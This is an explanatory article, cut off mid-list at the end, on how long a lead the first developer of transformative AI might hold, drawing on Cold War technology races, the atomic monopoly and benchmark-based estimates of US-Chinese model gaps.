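# How long a lead the first developer of transformative AI would have

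## What a lead window is and whose lead is meant

A lead window is the time from when one developer's AI reaches a given capability to when a named rival, or the public, has the same capability. Writers on AI policy mostly care about lead windows for transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects on the economy, science or power are comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Rivals would probably catch up with the first developer eventually, but writers disagree about how long that would take and how much a short lead is worth. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the company that makes the Claude models, puts the best American systems at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones and argues that firmer US policy could extend this lead to 12 to 24 months. Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership*, a commentary from a Washington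 think tank, treats two countries that are only months apart as effectively level and holds that how fast each improves matters as much as the gap between them.

### Basic terms

The systems at issue are general-purpose ones, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Such a model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set by training. During training, a program runs the model on text and other material, scores the output, and adjusts the weights so that the next output scores slightly better. It repeats these steps an enormous number of times.

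The finished weights are a file. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training, and can also train it further. Companies with closed models keep the file to themselves and let customers send requests to the model over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose file anyone can download, run and modify. Anthropic points out that anyone can therefore also remove the safeguards the developer built in.

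Training and running AI models both take computing power, or compute. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan's mathematical model of a pause in AI development between two rival states, defines compute as the chips, data centres and electricity that a laboratory runs. A laboratory can use compute to serve customers, to research stronger models or to research safer ones, and using it for one purpose leaves less for the others. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks used to score a model. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability that exists at the time.

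### Measuring from one event to another

Write T(A, c) for the date on which developer A first has a system with capability c, and T(B, c) for the date on which rival B has one. A's lead window over B at c is then

T(B, c) − T(A, c).

Anyone who quotes a lead should therefore specify the capability, the rival, and what counts as having the capability. The last of these matters because a company may finish a model months before selling it, so a lead measured from release to release can differ a good deal from one measured from when the model first worked inside the company.

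"Transformative AI" does not specify a value of c. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists faster economic growth, automated research, new ways of forming beliefs and shifts in military power among the changes AI might bring, and argues that their order is uncertain and important. A developer could be first to automate AI research but second to build cheap robots. Authors who need a date therefore choose a milestone. Anthropic's is a "country of geniuses in a data center". *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal for American regulation from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the Automated Coder, the point at which companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. A developer's lead may be quite different at these two milestones.

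A difference in test scores is not a lead window either. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which disputes the assumption that an American lead would last, cites scores from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking built on users' votes. The top US model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. This is evidence that the gap was narrowing, but converting it to months requires knowing how fast scores were rising.

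### Three rivals

On 1 January, a hypothetical company, Alder, finishes a model that can do a month of a skilled programmer's work unaided. A competitor in the same city matches it on 1 February, and the best laboratory in another country does so on 1 August. On 1 November, somebody publishes an equally capable open-weight model, which makes the capability available to anyone with the hardware. Alder's lead is one month over the local competitor, seven months over the foreign laboratory, and ten months over those who rely on the open-weight model.

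Each figure suits a different decision. If Alder is deciding whether it can hold its model back for extra testing without losing customers, the one-month lead is relevant. A defence ministry in Alder's country cares about the seven-month lead. The people who have to patch software before criminals get hold of an automated programmer have ten months at most, and less if Alder sells access to customers it cannot vet. Policy can also change which rival matters. If Alder's government makes every domestic company slow down together, the foreign laboratory sets the limit instead of the domestic competitor.

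The windows can also end at the same time. Had the foreign laboratory published its weights on the day it finished, Alder's lead over the public would have fallen from ten months to seven. This could plausibly happen, since Chinese laboratories, according to Anthropic, often release powerful models as open-weight, though they seem lately to keep their best ones back. As a rough guide, a November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

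### The leader's own conduct

The lead window between two developers can change because followers learn from leaders. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months but estimates that China would need roughly a year to catch up if American companies stopped. The first figure is a backward-looking gap, meaning how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The second is a forward-looking gap, meaning how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. When a leader first reaches a capability, its lead window for that capability is a forward-looking gap that someone has to forecast. Once the rival reaches the same capability, the window is a backward-looking gap that can be calculated from the two dates.

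Gan gives a mechanism for the difference. In the model, the follower's monthly progress is its own research plus a fixed fraction, about 11%, of its remaining distance to the leader. This added progress represents ideas that leak or spread from the frontier, and it initially makes up about 81% of the progress of a follower six months behind. Once the leader halts, the follower has less left to copy as it catches up, so it slows down and takes 12 months to close a six-month lag. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months.

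Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and fitted the model to them, so the 12 months are not independent support for that group's estimate. The 81% follows from those two judgments, and nobody has measured it. The model still supports the qualitative point that the more a follower depends on copying, the longer a leader that stops will stay ahead.

### Why the length matters

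A developer that worries about dangerous AI might use its lead to try to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous system, or to have its early systems help make later ones safe. It would have to do either before rivals catch up, or at least before less careful rivals do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) states the problem most bluntly. Yudkowsky has long argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as capable as people across all kinds of mental work, would kill everyone if built with present methods. The essay claims that two years after the leading actor is able to destroy the world, five other actors will be able to do so too, because the chips that train AI are everywhere and people keep improving and publishing the algorithms. As chips and algorithms improve, actors with a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power can build the same thing.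 Yudkowsky argues that if all the large developers hold back together, they only postpone the deadline, unless progress in hardware and software stops altogether.

From this Yudkowsky infers that a careful leader cannot just build something weak and harmless, since that would not stop a less careful company from building something strong six months later. The leader would have to use its AI for a "pivotal act", a single large act that keeps everyone else from building a dangerous system. His placeholder example is "burn all GPUs" (the chips in question), which he uses as a rough gauge of the power required and explicitly not as a plan. An AI that could do that would be dangerous, so the leader has to solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI to act as its makers intend. It has to do so for a very powerful system, at the first serious attempt and within the lead window.

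The essay gives no calculation for the two years, and the figure varies. Elsewhere in the same list, a large rival catches up after six months, an open-source group catches up after a year, and the world's destruction is something to prevent "in six months or three years". Some of that variation may reflect different rivals. The difference between six months and three years hardly affects Yudkowsky's pessimism, because in his view no window of that length is long enough, but it matters a great deal to anyone who thinks alignment is merely hard. The premises have also aged. The United States now restricts exports of the best chips to China, so whether chips are still "everywhere" in the sense the argument needs is an empirical question.

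Leopold Aschenbrenner's widely read essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) starts from similar time spans but is far more hopeful about what they could make possible. Aschenbrenner expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply until it yields superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability. He considers this the most dangerous period. In a close race, each side fears that the other will get through it first, and neither dares to slow down. A side with a comfortable lead can use part of it for safety, for example by pausing for six months partway through or by moving much of its compute from capability to alignment. Aschenbrenner therefore claims that every month of lead matters for safety, and that the difference between two years and two months could decide the outcome.

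A six-month pause uses up a quarter of a two-year lead and is longer than an entire two-month lead. If followers rely heavily on the leader's ideas, the pause slows them too, so the leader loses somewhat less of its lead than this calculation suggests. If followers can steal the finished weights, the leader's real lead is much smaller than the calculation assumes. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that American laboratories were so poorly protected that China could steal them.

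Anthropic made much the same case in 2026, arguing that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. Anthropic competes commercially with the Chinese laboratories whose access to chips it wants to limit. That doesn't refute its argument, but it is a reason to ask for evidence that developers with a lead use it to be more cautious.

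Pursuing a lead may also destroy its value. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that whether a rival races depends partly on one's own actions. A country that races to gain a safety margin may provoke its rival into racing too, and end up with the same narrow margin, a faster pace and less safety work done. Aschenbrenner would reply that an arms-control treaty on AI is too easy to break when a few months' advantage could be decisive. The dispute therefore depends on whether restraint by one side brings restraint from the other, and whether a leader with time to spare would use it for safety. Knowing the length of the lead doesn't answer either question. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, offers separate plans for using ten years, one to three years, and two to nine months of lead time.

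### Decisive strategic advantage

Discussions of leads often turn into discussions of domination. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in the 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". That is a degree of power, whereas a lead window is a length of time, so a developer could easily have a lead window without a decisive strategic advantage.

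The speed of progress connects them. Aschenbrenner's comparison is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed a large Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. If superintelligence packed a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of two or three years would equal one of 20 or 30 years at the old pace. The conversion depends on inventions becoming working weapons just as quickly, and Aschenbrenner admits that frictions could slow things down.

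Gan's scenario shows how unevenly a lead in months could convert into a lead in capability. Its scale runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, progress along the whole scale takes 18 months, with about 15 for the first half and three for the second. A six-month lag at the start is therefore about 6% of the scale, while a three-month lag at the end is half of it. These numbers are assumptions chosen for illustration, but they explain how Aschenbrenner can think mere months might be decisive during an intelligence explosion while Brookings can call months a dead heat. Aschenbrenner has the end of such a curve in mind, and Brookings is thinking of progress at its recent pace.

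Power also depends on what everyone else has. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening destruction. The standard hard case is the American atomic monopoly after 1945. In the comments under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, two readers took it for granted that America had the bomb first but disagreed about whether that was enough. One argued that the United States could have dominated the world had it bombed Soviet cities at once and kept building. The other replied that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that a few more ruined cities would not have crippled it.

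Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that even the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage. If it did not, they say, the countries that lost the race could at least resist it together, and might eventually catch up.

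## How long technological leads lasted before AI

Nobody has yet observed a lead in transformative AI, so forecasters often start from how long leads in earlier technologies lasted. The best-known collection of cases is in chapter 5 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom looked at the usual historical gap between the first and second developers of an important technology to help judge whether one AI project could get far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

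Some ancient technological leads lasted many centuries. China kept a monopoly on silk for more than two thousand years, partly by executing people who revealed the technique, and Europeans mastered porcelain over a thousand years after Chinese potters did. Bostrom thinks knowledge has spread faster over time, so he gives more attention to six contests between the United States and the Soviet Union.

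### Six Cold War races

The dates and gaps below are Bostrom's. "Intercontinental missile" here counts only deployed missiles with a range above 5,000 km, and "multiple-warhead missile" means one whose warheads can hit different targets.

| Technology | First state | Second state | Gap in months | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission (atomic) bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 | Britain, 1952 |
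| Fusion (hydrogen) bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 | Britain, 1957 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 | China, 2003 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 | Britain, 1968 (bought from the US) |
| Multiple-warhead missile | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 | Britain, 1979 |

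Bostrom concludes that leads of a few months to a few years are typical. Three of the six leads lasted four months or less and the other three lasted at least three years, so none is close to the average of about 26 months.

Some of these figures depend heavily on what counts as catching up, and Bostrom admits in a note that such gaps are "often somewhat arbitrary". In August 1953, nine months after the first American hydrogen bomb test, the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used fusion but got most of its power from fission. The 36-month gap for the hydrogen bomb is measured to November 1955, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got most of its power from fusion. The one-month gap in human spaceflight is between Yuri Gagarin's orbit of the Earth and Alan Shepard's 15-minute suborbital flight. An American first orbited the Earth ten months after Gagarin.

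The sample is also narrow, because the same two superpowers ran all six races with large state budgets, and the loser eventually succeeded each time. It omits the crewed Moon landing, which the Soviet Union never matched. States with fewer resources took far longer, succeeding between five and 61 years after the leader by Bostrom's dates. The six gaps are therefore evidence about a leader's nearest and best-funded rival, and would badly understate its lead over most other countries.

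To make a prediction about AI, Bostrom compares these gaps with the length of a "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. If a takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else starts. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it together. A two-week takeoff would have left the leader alone in all six historical cases, a two-year takeoff in only three, and a ten-year takeoff in none. The prediction therefore depends on the speed of takeoff at least as much as on the gaps, and the Cold War cases provide no evidence about that speed.

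One project could become dominant even if its takeoff overlapped with a rival's. Bostrom imagines a one-year takeoff in which the first nine months are slow and the last three are fast, because by then the AI does most of the work of improving itself. A project with a six-month lead would finish its takeoff three months before its rival reached the fast stage.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in a contribution to Katja Grace's reading group that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or wartime coalition, because their owners gain more by selling them widely. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. By the same arithmetic, a company that spends $100 billion a year would need a hundredfold jump, so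 his argument weakens as the leading developers' budgets grow.

### The atomic monopoly

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years and six weeks, from the first US test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), by the philosopher Toby Ord, helps explain why it lasted that long.

Making the material for an atomic bomb took far more money and labour than designing the bomb. Scientific work accounted for 8% of the cost of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, while about two thirds of the money went on building facilities. At its peak the project employed around 125,000 people. Its plutonium work used about 500 tonnes of natural uranium, and a single graphite reactor needed about 50 tonnes. In 1943 the Soviet Union had a couple of tonnes. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain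 controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore. Igor Kurchatov, who ran the Soviet programme, said that uranium taken from defeated Germany brought forward his first plutonium reactor by about a year.

The Soviet government also started late. It gave the bomb low priority after the German invasion of 1941, and in 1943 the programme had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. Hiroshima removed the risk of spending a fortune on a bomb that might never work, and the Soviet Union then made the bomb its top national priority. It took four more years to build one, whereas the Americans had taken about three after committing in earnest in September 1942. The Soviet Union was slower even though it knew the bomb would work and had stolen detailed plans for it. The most likely reason seems to be that the country was wrecked by war and short of uranium and industrial plant.

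Spying still helped the Soviet Union a good deal. Ord reports a common estimate that it saved one to two years, and the Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two. The historian David Holloway put it at months or even years (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995). If one to two years is right, the American monopoly would have lasted five or six years without spying. The higher estimate rests largely on what spies reported about plutonium. In March 1943, more than two years before the American government published a report on the project, they reported that reactors could make plutonium and that it would work in a bomb. The published report also helped. Between its first and second releases, officials cut a sentence on reactor poisoning, a problem that can stop a reactor from running, and Soviet readers noticed the cut when they compared the two versions line by line.

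Well-informed Americans mostly overestimated how long their monopoly would last, which was a forward-looking gap in the terms of the previous section. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project and had a low opinion of Soviet engineers, told Congress that the Soviet Union would need twenty years, according to Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010). Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, a history of these forecasts, describes a group of physicists who came much closer, estimating five years from 1946. The physicist Arthur Compton said in 1948 that it would take at least four more years and that he would not be surprised if it took until 1970. The CIA later attributed its own analysts' mistake to using the American programme as a timetable. They had not allowed for what the Soviets gained from published information, espionage,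 German scientists and the knowledge that a bomb was possible.

During much of the monopoly, the United States had very few bombs. In September 1945 the Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 and ideally 466. Figures declassified by the US Department of Energy (1993) show 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. The total passed 123 only in 1949, the year the monopoly ended, when it reached 170. Technical trouble at the plutonium reactor threatened to cut production further. In American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), a witness recalls that President Truman "looked grim and gray" on learning in 1947 how small the stockpile was.

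The United States had a long lead in building a bomb but a much shorter one in having a large arsenal. The Federation of American Scientists says the West was also not inclined to use its monopoly to attack or to take risks to expand, so the small stockpile only partly explains why the monopoly changed so little. Norris (2013) argues in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* that the Soviet Union eventually matched each later American advance, including the hydrogen bomb and more accurate missiles, and that the United States could never take advantage of its superiority.

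### Leads of three years or more

Companies may behave differently from states in an arms race. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, asked readers of an online forum how often one organisation is three or more years ahead of its nearest competitor. He wasn't much interested in leads in niches that nobody else wanted. He said solid statistics would be the best answer, but readers gave him anecdotes.

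One reader proposed Google as an example of a long lead, arguing that even a rival with unlimited money would need more than three years to copy its search engine and the infrastructure behind it. The reader also found that DuckDuckGo, a much smaller search company, still had clearly worse results after more than a decade of work. The DuckDuckGo comparison is decent evidence that a lead over a poorer competitor can last, but it doesn't show how quickly an equally rich one would catch up.

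Another reader suggested Xerox PARC, the company laboratory where researchers in the 1970s and early 1980s invented Ethernet networking and the desktop metaphor for computer screens. Xerox paid for a computer on every researcher's desk when hardly anyone else could. Once manufacturers were mass-producing personal computers, the laboratory could no longer stay ahead of what businesses and consumers could buy.

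One reader suggested that some long leads last because rivals aren't trying to catch up. NASA is arguably fifty years ahead in sending people to the Moon, mainly because other countries stopped thinking it was worth the money. The reader said much the same of American stealth aircraft, since rivals never invested heavily in them and better radar has made them less useful. A well-funded competitor that is three years behind may be waiting to see whether the technology is worth having. On this view, three-year leads should be rare where several rich organisations already want the same technology, as they do in AI.

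### How far the comparison with AI holds

Once an AI developer has trained a model, it can copy the weights in minutes and run as many copies as its chips allow. It could therefore use its lead at once, whereas Truman had to wait years for a nuclear arsenal. Easy copying also makes the lead more fragile, because a rival that steals the weights has the finished model, while Soviet spies obtained only instructions for building a bomb. A rival that has to train its own model still needs chips, data centres and electricity, which are fairly comparable to the uranium and reactors needed for a bomb.

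Bostrom thinks mathematical discoveries may be a better analogy for AI than nuclear bombs are, because such discoveries need no new physical infrastructure. His example is public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. British government cryptographers had known the main ideas since the early 1970s, and academics published their own versions in 1976 and 1978. So a lead can last several years even when the follower doesn't need to build factories. But the academics didn't know they were behind, whereas a company that sells access to its best model shows every rival what can be done. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* suggests that AI laboratories may respond to one another's breakthroughs as runners did to the first four-minute mile, by trying harder once they know something is possible. The Soviet government similarly put more effort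 into building an atomic bomb after Hiroshima.

Patents probably won't delay followers for long when the stakes are high. The physicist Leo Szilard applied for a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty two years later to keep it secret. Ord finds that the patent made almost no difference to the race for the bomb. Kokotajlo likewise doubted that patent law could stop several projects from racing to build AGI.

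Missing know-how is a more serious obstacle, as two wartime mistakes show. German scientists wrongly measured how well graphite would work in a reactor, gave up on it and never found the error. They had to rely on heavy water from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Soviet scientists assumed that the uranium in a reactor had to be evenly mixed with graphite or heavy water, and wrongly concluded that a reactor would run only on enriched uranium, which they could not make. When spies reported in 1943 that the Americans and British were working on reactors with natural uranium, the Soviets found the right arrangement almost immediately. A follower can lose years because it lacks a single fact and catch up quickly once it learns that fact, so any lead that depends on secrecy is hard to forecast. Ord also suspects that companies in peacetime would find secrets harder to keep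 than the wartime bomb programme did.

Historically, a rival with comparable resources that badly wanted a technology usually got it within about five years of the first developer, and sometimes within a few months. A lead of decades over such a rival would be very surprising. The cases are too few and too varied to predict where in that range AI will fall, and none of these earlier technologies could speed up its own development, as AI might.

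That last difference affects how much a month of lead is worth. Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) argued, as Aschenbrenner later did, that faster progress could make a short lead worth as much as one of 30 years. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, Kokotajlo's essay put that short lead at 0.3 to 3 years. In a later note on the Center on Long-Term Risk's copy, he wrote that the argument "made a big mistake". Faster progress also shortens leads, because staying a year ahead when everyone innovates ten times as fast takes ten times as many ideas that rivals lack. If the number of such ideas stayed the same, a lead as large as the atomic monopoly would last about five months.

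## How a lead is measured in months

The leads in the previous section were measured between dated events, such as the first American bomb test and the first Soviet one. AI has few such events. A new model usually beats an older rival at some tasks and loses to it at others, so the day it caught up depends on how the tasks are weighted. Analysts therefore combine each model's test results into one score and look up when the leader first released a model that scored as high as the follower's. For one Chinese model released in April 2026, this procedure has produced estimates from two months to more than eight.

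### From test answers to a score

Averaging test results would mislead, because few models have taken all the same tests and some tests are much harder than others. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, deals with this by estimating each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) applied it to DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, treating AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

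Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

The logistic function σ rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve and equals one half when ability equals difficulty. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks.

The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θᵢ − δⱼ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds, so a given difference in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI scales its scores so that 200 points triple the odds. It put GPT-5.5, then the best public model from the American company OpenAI, at 1260 and DeepSeek V4 at 800. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by 3^(460/200), or about 12.5. CAISI's *Assessment of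 Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the same kind of scale as 400 points for a tenfold increase, which would give about 14. These figures put GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task at roughly 13 times DeepSeek V4's.

With 13 times DeepSeek V4's odds of success, GPT-5.5 solves a task 93% of the time if V4 solves it half the time, and 59% of the time if V4 solves it one time in ten. But if V4 already solves it 97% of the time, GPT-5.5 solves it 99.8% of the time, so easy tests barely separate the two. Whole benchmarks also understate the difference, because they mix easy and hard tasks. On PortBench, a programming test, GPT-5.5 scores 78% and V4 scores 44%, so GPT-5.5's odds are only 4.5 times V4's.

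To express the lead in months, CAISI looked for an American model about as capable as V4 and found GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. If GPT-5 also belongs near 800 points, the American frontier gained about 460 points in those months, and its odds of success on a given task tripled slightly more often than once every four months.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI publishes a similar scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which according to Epoch AI's *Overview* combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the expected score of model m on benchmark b:

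performance(m, b) = σ(α_b [C_m − D_b]).

C is the model's capability, measured by its ECI score, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, sets how sharply a benchmark separates models of similar capability, and CAISI's formula has no counterpart to it. Epoch gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 ECI points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

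The units are arbitrary. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two. It requires at least four benchmark results for each model and refits the whole scale as results come in, so a model's score can shift without anyone retesting it. Epoch changed the fitting method on 4 November 2026, according to *Our latest work*, its list of publications, and the scores below predate that change.

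*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, points out that the fit uses no information about dates or computing power. Any trend over time is therefore a finding, not an assumption of the method. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, one point corresponds to about 26 days.

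Epoch AI reports that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight model was on average 8 points behind the frontier. Dividing that gap by the trend in points per month gives a lag of about seven months. Epoch used a different method and estimated four months. For each day in the period, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the frontier was not significantly better. This rule counts a statistical tie as catching up. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the estimate rose to six months. An analyst could therefore correctly report four, six or seven months from the same scores.

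### Looking back, looking ahead and the case of Kimi K3

All these figures are backward-looking gaps. Suppose the leader is V points ahead, the leader gains b points a month and the follower gains d. If both keep to straight lines, then

backward-looking gap = V / b, and forward-looking gap = V / d.

A lead in months can mean the time since the leader was at the follower's present level, or the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal only if both developers improve at the same rate. If the leader gains 14 points a year and the follower gains 10, an 8-point gap is a lead of about seven months by the first measure and almost ten by the second.

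Scores rise in jumps because developers release models weeks or months apart, so the follower's score rarely equals any of the leader's. An analyst can find the frontier models that scored just below and just above the follower's model and report the time since each came out. The analyst can also fit a trend line to each side's best models and measure how many months apart the lines are. The first method describes only one release, while trend lines smooth out lucky releases but also hide real changes of pace.

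A blogger who writes as scaling01 did both for Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. Moonshot's own results had it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model one week old, on 19. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, reported these gaps:

| Method | Months |
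|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, neighbouring models | 1.2 to 1.6 behind |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 behind |
| Preliminary ECI, neighbouring models | 4.4 to 5.3 behind |
| Preliminary ECI, trend lines | 6.1 behind |
| ECI forecast for Chinese models to match Mythos Preview | about 11 from its launch |

The Artificial Analysis index comes from an independent testing firm. Kimi K3's score fell between those of Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5, released 37 days earlier, so the first bracket is 37 to 49 days. scaling01 considers this index a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor one to general capability. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of its weight, people choose the weights by hand, and the index doesn't adjust for how hard each benchmark is.

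Epoch had not yet scored Kimi K3, so scaling01 estimated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 from the available results. That placed it between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex from 5 February and GPT-5.4 Pro from 5 March. Epoch's later score of 157.3 was higher but still between the same two models, so the estimated lag remained 4.4 to 5.3 months. Another blogger, thezvi, relied less on calculation in *On Kimi K3* and reached a similar estimate of at least four months behind, with a median guess of six.

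The bracket is less precise than it looks, because its ends are two release dates and it leaves out the uncertainty in the score itself. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. The American trend line passed the first value in early December 2025 and the second in mid-April 2026, so uncertainty about this one score allows a gap of anywhere from about three to seven months. A follower's backward-looking gap is also smallest on launch day and grows as the leader's later releases age, until the follower's developer releases something better. That is a reason to prefer averages over many days, like Epoch's.

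The last row of the table is a projection for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. scaling01 estimated its ECI at 161. The line through the best Chinese models reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, 11 months after the announcement, with a 90% band from 8.7 to 14.4 months. Separate lines fitted to Moonshot and to Z.ai, another Chinese laboratory, reach 161 in late December 2026, a little under nine months after the announcement. The band doesn't include the uncertainty in Mythos Preview's score, for which the estimate ranged from 158 to 166. If the score were 166, Moonshot would need more than four extra months to match it at its pace of 13.8 points a year. Anthropic's staff had been using a version of the model since 24 February, and counting from then would add six weeks to the lead.

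Extending a straight line far into the future is even riskier. scaling01's trend lines show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on the ECI. Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extended a line through the shrinking gap on one index and projected that open models would catch up around 3 December 2026. Its author treated the date as a joke, then repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks. In mid-October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* still put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

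A deeper objection is that equal steps on the ECI may not be equal improvements in capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where modelling assumptions decide how large each step is, so a rise from 115 to 130 need not be the same improvement as one from 85 to 100. This is a problem for trend lines and forecasts, which depend on the size of the steps, but much less so for a bracket between neighbouring models, which depends only on their order. The order also becomes doubtful if capability consists of several skills, because a follower could be level with the leader on one and a year behind on another. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore replaces the single scale with four separate skills.

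### Why the choice of tests matters

The measured lead can vary widely with the choice of benchmarks, as it did for DeepSeek V4. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, CAISI found that V4 looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were some two months old. On CAISI's own set, V4 was eight months behind. DeepSeek wrote in its technical paper that V4 trails the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

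Other testers disagree in the same way, even about a single model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since any closed model first scored as high on the Artificial Analysis index. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on narrow hacking tasks and on "cyber ranges", which require longer chains of actions.

| Model | Tests | Comparable US model | Months behind |
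|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's selection, read by CAISI | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | about 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb | Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's selection | GPT-5 | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's general tests | GPT-5.2 | about 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | about 4 |
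| GLM-5.2 | AISI's cyber ranges | Opus 4.5 | about 7 |

The estimates differ partly because developers can prepare for public tests. A study of 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, set thresholds on each test, usually at every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 crossed the same ones on 20 January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. From about 110 measurements, the study put open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

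A good part of the difference probably arises because makers of open models train on public test questions, or on tasks very like them. But the public and private tests differ in other ways too. All three of the study's reasoning benchmarks were private, so the private group measured somewhat different skills. People who run private tests often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions from the Chinese developers, and a badly configured host can make an open model look worse than it is. OpenAI also had access to some questions in FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which could have made the closed models look better.

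CAISI avoided the hosting problem by downloading the weights and running V4 itself, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one science benchmark to check its set-up. The critics had other complaints. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, an issue of a newsletter on open models, traced the large gap to three of the nine tests V4 took:

- PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published
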